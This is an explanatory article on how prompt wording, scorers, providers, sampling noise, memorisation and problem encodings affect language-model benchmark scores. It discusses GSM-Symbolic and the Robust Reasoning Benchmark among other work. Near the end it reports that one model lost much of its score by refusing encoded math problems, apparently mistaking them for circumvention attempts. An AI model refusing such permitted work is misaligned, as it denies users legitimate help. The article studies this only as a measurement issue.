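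With one-token answers, 24 of the 35 combinations of model and type of word changed accuracy significantly. With free-form answers, only four did, and about two would be expected by chance. The table shows accuracy with and without a random word for four of the models:

| Model | One token: original | One token: random word | Free-form: original | Free-form: random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7% | 60.3% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
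| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4% | 15.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9% | 30.4% | 38.2% | 34.3% |

Gemini's accuracy loss shrinks from 13 points with one-token answers to less than 2 with free-form answers. A random word may lead the model to open with a remark instead of the answer, and a one-token response has no room for both. Free-form answering also gives the model space to reason, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from scoring. Refusals can't explain Gemini's losses. On GSM8K, a random word lowered its one-token accuracy from 82% to 53%, but it refused only about 0.1% of the questions.

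Qwen2.5-7B lost slightly more points with free-form answers than with one-token answers, so at least one model is still sensitive when it can answer freely. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the original questions fell by almost half with free-form answers, so they are not necessarily the better test of what a model knows.

### Settings and providers

Even with a fixed prompt and a good scorer, the score depends on how the evaluator runs the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular libraries that run GPQA Diamond. They use different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions in the benchmark, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same implementation varied about as much.

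The largest differences came from the companies that host open models and sell access to them. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Epoch AI found that some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, while others returned responses that were empty or cut off early. It tried each failed request up to three times before counting it as a wrong answer. It did this to compare providers, and doesn't normally report benchmark scores that include such errors.

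Responses cut off by a token limit can look like prompt sensitivity. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of its responses on GPQA Diamond, and several providers set lower limits. A prompt that leads to longer reasoning would lose more answers to such a limit, even if the model would do equally well with both prompts without it. An evaluator who ran two prompt variants through different providers could find a gap of tens of points caused by the providers' limits rather than the wording.

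### Errors by the judge

A model can look more robust under a judge than under a rule because the judge recognises correct answers that the rule misses, or because the judge is too lenient. A judge that accepted every response would give every model perfect robustness, so low variation under a judge is not enough to show that the judge is right. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier test of 13 judges, which found that they generally tended to be lenient.

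Hua and colleagues' judge agreed well with the student markers on most benchmarks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.98 on ARC-Challenge and GPQA Diamond. Kappa was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the students agreed with each other only slightly better there. The researchers also repeated the ARC-Challenge scoring with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found similar results for most models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own. Errors by one of the judges could account for much of the difference.

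The judge's decision may also depend on how the evaluator words its instructions, which Hua and colleagues did not test. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks, each with two equivalent instructions. They ran each judge twice with each instruction so that they could subtract its disagreement with itself on identical prompts. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a practically important effect. The largest effect, about three times the next largest, was on rating the coherence of summaries from one to five.

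These judges had no reference answer. Checking whether a response matches a known answer is much easier than rating a summary, so Hua and colleagues' judge was probably more consistent. But a judge is also sensitive to its prompt, and evaluators have to measure that sensitivity before they can attribute the remaining variation to the model being tested.

### When the format is part of the task

A scorer that ignores format measures whether the model knows the answer, but a company whose software reads the first character of each response also needs the answer to be in the right place. The wording of a prompt can strongly affect whether software can read the response. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked Mistral-7B to state its confidence as a number after each SST-2 question. It gave a readable number at least 94% of the time with three of the four prompts, but 0.2% of the time with the fourth.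 The eight-token limit on these replies may have cut some of them short, but a product with the same limit would have the same problem.

Whether an error comes from the model or the scorer depends on what the prompt asks for. Someone who needs a bare letter can fairly mark down a model that writes a sentence. In the energy example, the prompt asked for the letter on the last line and the model put it there, so the error came from the scorer.

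## Telling a prompt effect from chance

Even with a perfect scorer, a model can get an item right in one wording and wrong in another just because of sampling noise, the randomness in how it generates text. Suppose a model solves the baker's problem half the time, however the evaluator words it. If the evaluator samples one response to each of two variants, one will be right and the other wrong half the time, the same rate as for two responses to a single variant.

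A real prompt effect adds surprisingly little disagreement. Let the chance of success be $p_1$ on one variant and $p_2$ on the other. Single responses to the two variants disagree with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$. Two repeats disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ on the first variant and $2p_2(1-p_2)$ on the second. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between variants leaves

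$$(p_1-p_2)^2 .$$

If rewording a prompt raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, responses to the two wordings disagree 52% of the time, while repeated responses to the same wording disagree 48% of the time. The 20-point effect therefore adds only 4 points of disagreement. Without repeats, an evaluator can't tell how much of the 52% comes from the wording. Romanou and colleagues collected one response per prompt, so they could give only upper bounds.

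### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero, so that the model always outputs the most probable token. Repeated runs often still differ, even though this setting should make them identical.

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. The software that runs a language model processes several requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends on the batch's size and shape. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores for the candidate tokens. If the top two candidates are almost tied, this difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the response may then differ too. According to the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), commercial services give varying output mainly because their load varies, which changes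 the batch size. Someone who sends a prompt to such a service can't control how many other people are using it.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's 32,640 token choices when it ran unbatched and in a batch of 32. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing, but batching changed 62 choices (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were closest. If changes occurred independently at that rate, a 400-token response would have a 53% chance of containing at least one.

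One check for this problem is not enough. In another of their tests, batching had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens. On inputs of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions, but a batch of 32 changed it at none. Two wordings of different length could therefore differ in how stable their output is. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an equally irregular pattern for one prompt to Qwen3-8B, whose output changed from the 58th token onward in a batch of 8 but did not change in batches of 32 or 128.

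Changes in hardware and batch size can affect benchmark scores, even at temperature zero. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at that temperature on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on AIME'24. With 32-bit numbers, it had none. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 point. The two models that don't write long chains of thought varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24, probably because shorter responses contain fewer near-ties between possible next tokens.

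Even perfectly repeatable output shows only which answer is most probable, not how probable it is. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives the right one a probability of 51% in one wording and 49% in another. At temperature zero, this small difference turns a right answer into a wrong one, while a fall from 95% to 55% doesn't change the answer.

### Thirty runs of the same prompt

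*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary when the prompt stays the same. They ran each configuration 30 times on six benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic puzzles to sonnet writing. One experiment compared 12 models. The other used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare ten reasoning strategies, such as writing a chain of thought or searching a tree of partial solutions.

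On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the top strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of paired runs, and the top model beat its nearest competitor in 88%. If an evaluator ran each of the two strategies once, the better one would not score higher almost a quarter of the time. With three runs, the typical 95% confidence interval for a score was about 5 points wide. It took 30 runs to narrow the interval to less than 2 points.

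Potatmitis and colleagues also split the variance in scores on individual items. Differences between whole runs accounted for only about 1% of it. About a quarter remained after they allowed for the benchmark, the system, the item, each system's success on each item, and the number of tokens used. They describe this remainder as variance that no observable design factor explains. Much of it is probably ordinary noise between repeats, since most of what can still vary is how the same system does on the same item from one run to the next. This noise mostly cancels out in a run's average.

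Lowering the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread of scores in the three strategies the researchers tested this way. They suggest that batching and random choices made by the strategies themselves may be causes, so this test doesn't show how much scores from a single plain prompt would vary. Better prompts and answer extraction raised the average score of all ten strategies but, according to the researchers, did not make repeated runs more consistent. Fixing a scorer removes one source of apparent fragility, but the variation between runs remains.

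### How large a difference chance produces

An evaluator who collects several responses to each variant can compare success rates instead of single answers. Suppose the model's chance of success on an item is $p$ in both of two conditions, with $n$ responses in each. The difference between the two observed success rates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. If it follows a normal distribution, its average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that:

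$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat p_1-\hat p_2|\approx\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{\pi n}} .$$

When the prompt has no effect, chance alone produces an average difference of 12.6 points between two conditions with 20 responses each for an item at 50% accuracy, and 5.5 points for one at 95%. (Without the normal approximation, the figures are 12.5 and 5.1.) The difference shrinks slowly as responses are added, so reducing it to one point at 50% accuracy would take about 3,200 responses in each condition.

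Looking only at the items that got worse inflates the noise further. If the model's true accuracy is 50% on every item and the prompt has no effect, the tenth of items with the largest apparent losses will still show an average loss of about 28 points.

### Meaningless words before the question

Zhang and colleagues designed their study of meaningless added text to allow for this noise. They drew ten texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, excluding strings common in English. They took up to 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. At a temperature of 1, each model answered every question twice with each text and 20 times without added text.

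Let $s_{i0}$ be the success rate on question $i$ without added text and $s_{ij}$ the rate with text $j$. With $M=10$ texts, the change on that question is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0} .$$

Instability, before the correction for noise, averages the absolute change over all $N$ questions. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lost the most:

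$$\text{instability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|,\qquad \text{worst-tail degradation}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in T}\Delta_i ,$$

where $T$ contains the $m$ questions with the lowest $\Delta_i$, and $m$ is a tenth of $N$, rounded up. For example, if ten questions out of 100 rise from 40% to 90%, another ten fall from 90% to 40%, and the rest stay the same, average accuracy doesn't change. But instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50.

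Both measures come out above zero even if the added text does nothing, so Zhang and colleagues estimate how large they would be by chance, using only the responses without added text:

1. For each question, take its 20 right-or-wrong marks from the responses without added text.
2. Draw 20 marks from these at random, allowing the same mark to come up more than once, and treat them as the results without added text.
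3. Draw ten pairs of marks from the same 20 and treat them as the results with the ten texts.
4. Calculate instability and worst-tail degradation from these simulated results.
5. Repeat the simulation 1,000 times, average the values, and subtract the averages from the real measurements.

The averages are the noise floor. This kind of resampling is called a bootstrap. The table shows the effect of the correction on GPQA for five of the eight models, in percentage points.

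| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability before correction | Noise floor | Instability after correction | Worst-tail degradation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

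Chance accounts for about half of GPT-5.5's raw instability and four fifths of gpt-oss-120b's, but only a fifth of Mistral's. The models' overall accuracy would not have reliably predicted their floors, meaning the instability expected from chance alone. DeepSeek is right 70% of the time and has a higher floor than Mistral, which is right 51% of the time. Mistral probably gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so its results vary little by chance.

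GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, although its instability reached 4.9. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability after correction, 13.6 points on GPQA, but an evaluator comparing averages would also have seen its accuracy rise by 8.5 points. Instability can't be smaller than the change in the average. Mistral had the highest worst-tail figure in the study, 53.2, although its average fell by only 3 points.

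Low instability can also result from low accuracy. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was 1.0 point, but it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly without added text. If its average accuracy stays the same, instability can't exceed 7.6 points, because accuracy can fall by at most 3.8 points on questions it got right and must rise by the same amount on others. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a low instability score may reflect this limit instead of robustness.

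### Checking the worst tail on separate responses

Selecting the questions with the largest losses and then averaging those same losses overstates the damage, because some of the questions were selected partly through bad luck. As a check on the bootstrap, Zhang and colleagues randomly split each question's responses into two halves, each with some responses from both conditions. They select the 10% of questions with the largest losses in one half and measure their loss in the other. Then they swap the halves, average the two results, and repeat this over 200 random splits.

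If a question entered the group through bad luck in one half, that luck would not carry over to the other half, so a model that the added text doesn't affect would score about zero. For all 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the entire 95% confidence interval was above zero. This is the study's best evidence that meaningless text changes success rates on some questions.

### What the noise correction can and cannot establish

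In 31 of the 32 combinations, the split-sample loss is larger than the loss after the bootstrap correction. For Mistral on GPQA, it is 61.7 points instead of 53.2. One likely reason is that the bootstrap correction subtracts too much when the effect is large. Suppose a question's true success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The measured change will average about 30 points, because noise raises it about as often as it lowers it. Subtracting a noise floor of about 12 points leaves only 18.

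When the added text has no effect, the error goes the other way. A model with a true success rate of 95% on a question gets all 20 responses right 36% of the time, and the bootstrap then estimates zero noise for that question. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the estimated noise floor for such a question is about 4 points, while the true noise is 5.1. A model that ignores the added text would therefore still show a little instability after the correction. Zhang and colleagues call their method a "noise-floor correction rather than an unbiased estimator" of the effect.

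Small corrected values are therefore hard to interpret. The 95% confidence interval for gpt-oss-120b's raw instability on GPQA is 5.2 to 8.2 points, which includes its noise floor of 5.3, so its corrected score of 1.2 is compatible with no prompt effect. However, its split-sample loss of 10.1 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 20.9, suggests that a few questions are sensitive to the prompt.

The correction also applies to a whole benchmark, not to single questions. At 50% accuracy with 20 responses per condition, about one question in 20 will change by more than 31 points through chance alone, so an evaluator who wants to identify the affected questions needs new responses to them. Because $\Delta_i$ averages over the ten texts, a question that improves with five texts and worsens by the same amount with the other five counts as stable. Instability can therefore understate the effect of any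 one text.

### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues find that each model's changes recur in separate responses. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in two random halves of the responses have an average correlation of 0.73. The changes are uncorrelated between different models, and noise can't explain this, since a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22. Two models share about eight of their 50 most degraded questions out of 500, compared with five by chance, so a company can't use one model's failures to predict another's.

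Adding ten tokens of meaningless words was enough to cause some instability, and longer texts usually caused more. GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation levelled off after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. The length of the added text also influenced which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000, so testing with short text gives little information about which questions long text will affect. The changes were more strongly correlated across different kinds of text of similar length. In a comparison of made-up words with random tokens, web pages and earlier questions and answers, the average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.37.

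### Reasoning and training

The models in the table reasoned little or not at all, so their figures are probably too high for models that reason at length. GPT-5.4's answers to "Compute 22 / 2 + 9" suggest that this is because a model that does the arithmetic before choosing has less need to correct itself. With and without the added text, GPT-5.4 first chose option A, 19. Without the text, it reached 20 in its explanation and switched to the right option. With the text, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept its first choice.

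Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 points to 1.3, and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Accuracy rose by only 3 points, too little to explain reductions of about two thirds. On SimpleQA, instability fell less, from 3.1 to 1.7. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable when Zhang and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from none to low, but its worst-tail degradation did not fall further between medium and high.

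Potatmitis and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not make scores more consistent from run to run. Their result doesn't contradict this one, because they compared effort settings on three models that all reason to some extent. They also measured the spread of whole-benchmark scores, which can stay the same while results on individual questions become more consistent.

Training can increase instability. Zhang and colleagues tested open models on MMLU by reading off the probability of the correct option, which avoids sampling noise. Google's Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 78.5% afterward, but its worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 points to 40.7. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy hardly changed, while its worst-tail degradation rose from 13.7 points to 21.3. In Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from throughout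 training, instability rose sharply when the model learned to imitate example responses. These experiments can't confirm the reason, but it may be that post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one option, so a change of preference moves the success rate further.

### Choosing what to compare with

An effect larger than the noise floor shows that a model reacts to a change in the prompt, but identifying which feature of the change matters requires a different comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone does not show gender bias.

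One recommended check is to compare any targeted edit with a harmless one that changes a similar number of tokens. When this was done for an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' demographics and to writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six.

Someone studying robustness to wording, however, is measuring the effect of paraphrasing, so paraphrased prompts can't serve as the baseline. If 14.1% of answers change, the cause could be mostly paraphrasing or mostly noise, depending on how many answers change when the model gets the original question twice. Yang and colleagues therefore also sampled repeated responses to unchanged prompts when they reanalyzed the earlier study.

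## Whether a changed reasoning problem is still the same problem

Repeated runs can show that a change to a prompt altered a model's success rate, but not that the effect is a flaw in the model. If the new version of a problem takes more work, even a good solver will get it wrong more often. This matters particularly for reasoning benchmarks, where a larger number makes a multiplication harder and an extra clause forces the solver to decide whether it is relevant.

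### From rewording to a new problem

The table takes the baker's problem through seven changes, roughly in order of how much of the original they discard.

| Change | Example | Answer | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A baker fills 7 bags with 6 rolls each, then sells 2 of the bags. How many rolls remain? | 30 | None |
| New names and objects | A florist ties 6 tulips into each bunch and makes 7 bunches. She sells 2 bunches. How many tulips are left? | 30 | None |
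| Encoding | left? are rolls many How bags. 2 sells She bags. 7 fills and bag each in rolls 6 puts baker A | 30 | Restoring the text |
| Irrelevant fact | The original, plus "Five of the rolls are slightly smaller than the rest." | 30 | Deciding that size doesn't matter |
| New numbers | The baker puts 48 rolls in each crate, fills 137 crates and sells 59. | 3,744 | Harder arithmetic |
| Relevant clause | The original, plus "She gives half of the remaining rolls to a neighbour." | 15 | Another step |
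| New problem of the same type | A school buys 8 boxes of 12 pencils and returns 3 boxes. How many pencils does it keep? | 60 | Depends on the problem |

The order is a poor guide to difficulty. Most people would find the pencil problem easier than reading the baker's problem backwards. An unchanged answer is also a poor guide, because the encoded version and the one with the irrelevant fact both keep the answer at 30 but take more work than the original. If an evaluator pools all seven changes into one robustness score, a low score could mean that a model is sensitive to wording or that it is bad at arithmetic.

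### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test built on such changes is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. Each template has conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on all of them, nearly always taking the most likely next token.

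Of the 25 models, 22 had lower average accuracy on the new versions than on the 100 originals. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Scores stayed close to the original ones when only the names were changed, and fell more when the numbers were changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

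Some rows of their results table look like copying errors. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b have identical means and standard deviations on the new problems, and so do the two versions of Llama3-8b. The largest fall in the table (Gemma-7b, from 50% to 25.6%) and the largest rise (Llama3-8b, from 61% to 74.6%) both come from these rows.

### Larger numbers and too few originals

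Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that the new problems may simply be harder. In the one template that the GSM-Symbolic paper prints in full, the original problem has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. The three researchers measured how often two of the models got plain additions right and estimated how much the larger numbers would lower accuracy on this template. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all three operations right fell from 86.6% with numbers near the original to 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point drop is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated drop was only 0.8 points.

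The example above is only one template, and Mirzadeh and colleagues responded to the concern about arithmetic by checking the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions. They found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a solution contains four equations, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2.3 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Arithmetic errors therefore probably explain some of this model's drop but not most of it.

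Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then compared the numbers in all the questions. GSM-Symbolic's are larger overall, and at the point where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below a given size differs by 12 percentage points. To measure the load of a question, they add up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in it:

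$$\gamma=\sum_{n}\log_{10} n .$$

For the baker's original problem, $\gamma$ is about 1.9, and for the version with 137 crates it is about 5.6.

They also reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that allows each template its own difficulty. Accuracy changed significantly for only eight models, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Four of those changes were no longer significant after controlling for $\gamma$. Ivanova and colleagues had used a simpler test on the published averages and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse and one did better. Two of Ivanova and colleagues' four results came from the suspicious Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b rows, and base Gemma-7b showed no significant change in the rerun.

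A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original problems, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about six points, and generating more new versions doesn't reduce it. Phi-3.5-mini's 5.9-point drop would be easy to miss. When Ivanova and colleagues tested seven of the less closely related models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest). A modest average drop is therefore likely, but the data don't show whether language models can reason.

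### What the spread across versions says

Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much scores varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b. Ivanova and colleagues answered that the scores of a model with a fixed chance of success would vary at least this much between sets of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a grade-school problem should get it right nearly every time, and that a fixed chance of success well below 100% is therefore itself a failure of reasoning.

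We can estimate how often that failure occurs from the published spread. Every set contains one version of each template, so the variance of a set's score is $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/100$, where $p$ is now the model's success rate across versions of one template. Gemma2-9b has a standard deviation of 2.99 points, which puts $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ at about 0.089. Its accuracy is 79.1%, so the total variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.165, and a little over half of that comes from differences between versions of the same template. Given two random versions of a problem, Gemma2-9b would get one right and the other wrong about 18% of the time, and GPT-4o would do so about 7% of the time.

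Ivanova and colleagues are right that the spread of averages is unremarkable, but the models did solve some versions of a problem and fail others. The names and numbers changed together, so the estimate can't separate arithmetic slips from mistakes in setting up the problem.

### Memorised test items

GSM8K has been public since 2021, and its questions have probably leaked into the training data of many models. A model that has memorised a question gets it right without solving it. This inflates the model's score on the original questions, so a drop on new versions reflects memorisation rather than harm from the changes themselves.

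Changing only the names in a problem is a poor test of whether a model has memorised the answer or works it out. If the answer is 30, both kinds of model will still answer 30 when the baker in the problem becomes a florist. The small effect of new names in GSM-Symbolic is therefore compatible with either explanation. New numbers do distinguish memorising from working the problem out, provided they are no harder to calculate with than the old ones.

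Another approach is to write new problems from scratch. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and complexity. The researchers compared the two sets on human solve rates, number of solution steps and size of the answers. They did not publish the new problems, to keep them out of training data. In the revised version of the paper, accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several model families showed a gap at almost every size, but many frontier models showed little or none. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was moderate, so memorisation seems to be only part of the explanation.

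In their rerun of GSM-Symbolic, Długosz and colleagues suspect that learned patterns caused the accuracy loss in two of the eight affected models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B. Both models lost accuracy only when the solved examples in the prompt kept their usual GSM8K wording, and larger numbers affected them little or not at all. Phi-2 still lost accuracy when the examples were reworded, but not when it wrote a Python function and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that poor arithmetic caused its loss. A drop in accuracy can evidently have different causes in different models, but these explanations are tentative because they depend on which of several tests were statistically significant.

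### Clauses that may or may not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues also removed a clause from problems or added one or two that affect the answer, such as a further price cut after 25 minutes of a phone call. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy was 84.4% with one clause fewer, 79.1% on the standard version, 68.1% with one more and 41.8% with two more. OpenAI's o1-preview stayed between 92.7% and 95.4%. These are new and longer problems, so a falling score is evidence of the limits of a model's ability but only weak evidence about its robustness. The spread in accuracy between problem sets also grew as problems got longer, but Ivanova and colleagues note that the variance expected by chance, which is proportional to $A(1-A)$ for accuracy $A$, grows whenever accuracy falls towards 50%.

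The other change, called NoOp, adds a statement that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five smaller kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% on the original problems to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 96% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 85% to 18%. Ivanova and colleagues found the drop significant for all 25 models.

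The kiwi problem has only one sensible reading. Another NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins if the buyers intend to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. Both o1 models excluded the donated items from the cost, which the scorer counted as an error. But the question makes the donation a condition, so a careful person might well assume that it affects the answer.

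*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the benchmark with frontier models from 2026. It finds that the effect is drastically smaller without the items whose added clause might affect the calculation, and concludes that the models had reasonably used information that could be important. Deciding which clauses might matter takes judgement, and the decision is more convincing if the person making it hasn't seen which items the models got wrong. But the 2024 drops are clearly a bad guide to how current models handle irrelevant facts.

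### The Robust Reasoning Benchmark

Encodings keep the numbers, the clauses and the answer, so they avoid many of these difficulties. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 encodings to the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a demanding high-school mathematics competition. Three change words, for example by putting "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers or by swapping terms for their opposites and listing the swaps. Three mix in a second problem, line by line, word by word or character by character. Three reverse the order of sentences, of words, or of the characters within each word. The last four arrange the text in a grid, for example in a "snake" that runs left to right on one row and right to left on the next.

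Each transformation is deterministic, and Golikov and colleagues confirmed with a script that they could recover the original text exactly. They told the model which rule they had used and instructed it to restore the problem before solving it, except for "not not", which needs no explanation. They tested eight models without tools, sampling eight responses per problem from the three commercial models and 16 from the five open ones.

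GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. The open models lost much more. For example, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model lost 53% (the largest average loss reported in the abstract is 54%). Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. But decoding is an extra task, and their results suggest that much of the loss occurs there. Let $d$ be the chance that a model restores the text correctly and $a$ its chance of solving the restored problem. If it can't solve a problem that it has failed to restore, its score is

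$$d\times a .$$

A model that can restore only 20% of the changed problems to a readable form, and solves 90% of those, would score 18%, even though it is as good at mathematics as before.

The grids give the clearest evidence. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 99% when the snake ran along the rows and 65% when it ran down the columns, while Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from reading the grid. All the models did relatively well with the word substitutions, which need little decoding. The open models did badly when the text was broken into single characters, probably because a token is usually longer than one character. A model with a code interpreter could undo most of these transformations with a short script.

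Decoding can also lower a model's accuracy even when the model decodes the problem correctly. In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew, so a long decoding may have a similar effect on the mathematics that follows. Responses to the encoded problems were also limited to 32,000 tokens, and a response that reached the limit counted as wrong. On one of the grids, the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote about 27,000 tokens on average and answered no problems correctly.

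### How refusals enter the score

Golikov and colleagues count refusals as failures. If a model solves 90% of the problems it attempts, encoded or not, but refuses half of the encoded ones, its score falls from 90% to 45%. A model that attempts every problem shows the same drop if encoding halves its accuracy.

The two models are equally useless on half of the prompts to a user who needs an answer, but for a researcher studying reasoning, the refusals are missing data. The 52% loss doesn't measure how well Claude would have done if it had attempted those prompts. Excluding the refusals would make Claude's accuracy look too good, because it mainly refused prompts that involve manipulating symbols, which were also hard for many other models. It is better to report the share of refusals alongside accuracy with and without them. Golikov and colleagues think that Claude's safety filters mistake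 the encoded text for an attempt to get around its restrictions, which is plausible but untested.

### Searching for harder versions

GSM-Symbolic draws its versions at random. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) argues that random draws make models look too robust because they can miss the versions most likely to cause failures. Its method, logic-preserving difficulty scaling, searches for names and numbers that make a template's problem hard for a particular model.

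The search needs a measure of difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues first collect 200 correct responses by the model to other versions of the template and average the model's internal activations over each response. They do the same for the response to a new version and measure how far it lies from the correct ones, taking into account how much those vary. On GSM-Symbolic templates, a wrong response from Llama-3.1-8B was farther away than a right one in 80% of random pairs. The search then works as follows:

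1. Start with one version of the problem.
2. Change one name or number at a time to produce many neighbouring versions, and add some random ones.
3. Use a cheap estimate based only on the text of the question to choose 16 candidates for each version, including some at random.
4. Have the model answer the candidates and measure the difficulty of each.
5. Keep the 16 hardest versions found so far and repeat, for 15 rounds.

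After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B got none of the retained versions right on the typical template. Mondorf and colleagues then averaged accuracy over every version the search tried and compared it with accuracy on the original GSM8K problems. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy dropped by 17.6% with the search and by 9.7% with the same number of random versions. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%, respectively. All seven models they tested are open models from 2024, and the difficulty measure requires access to a model's activations, which developers of closed models do not provide.

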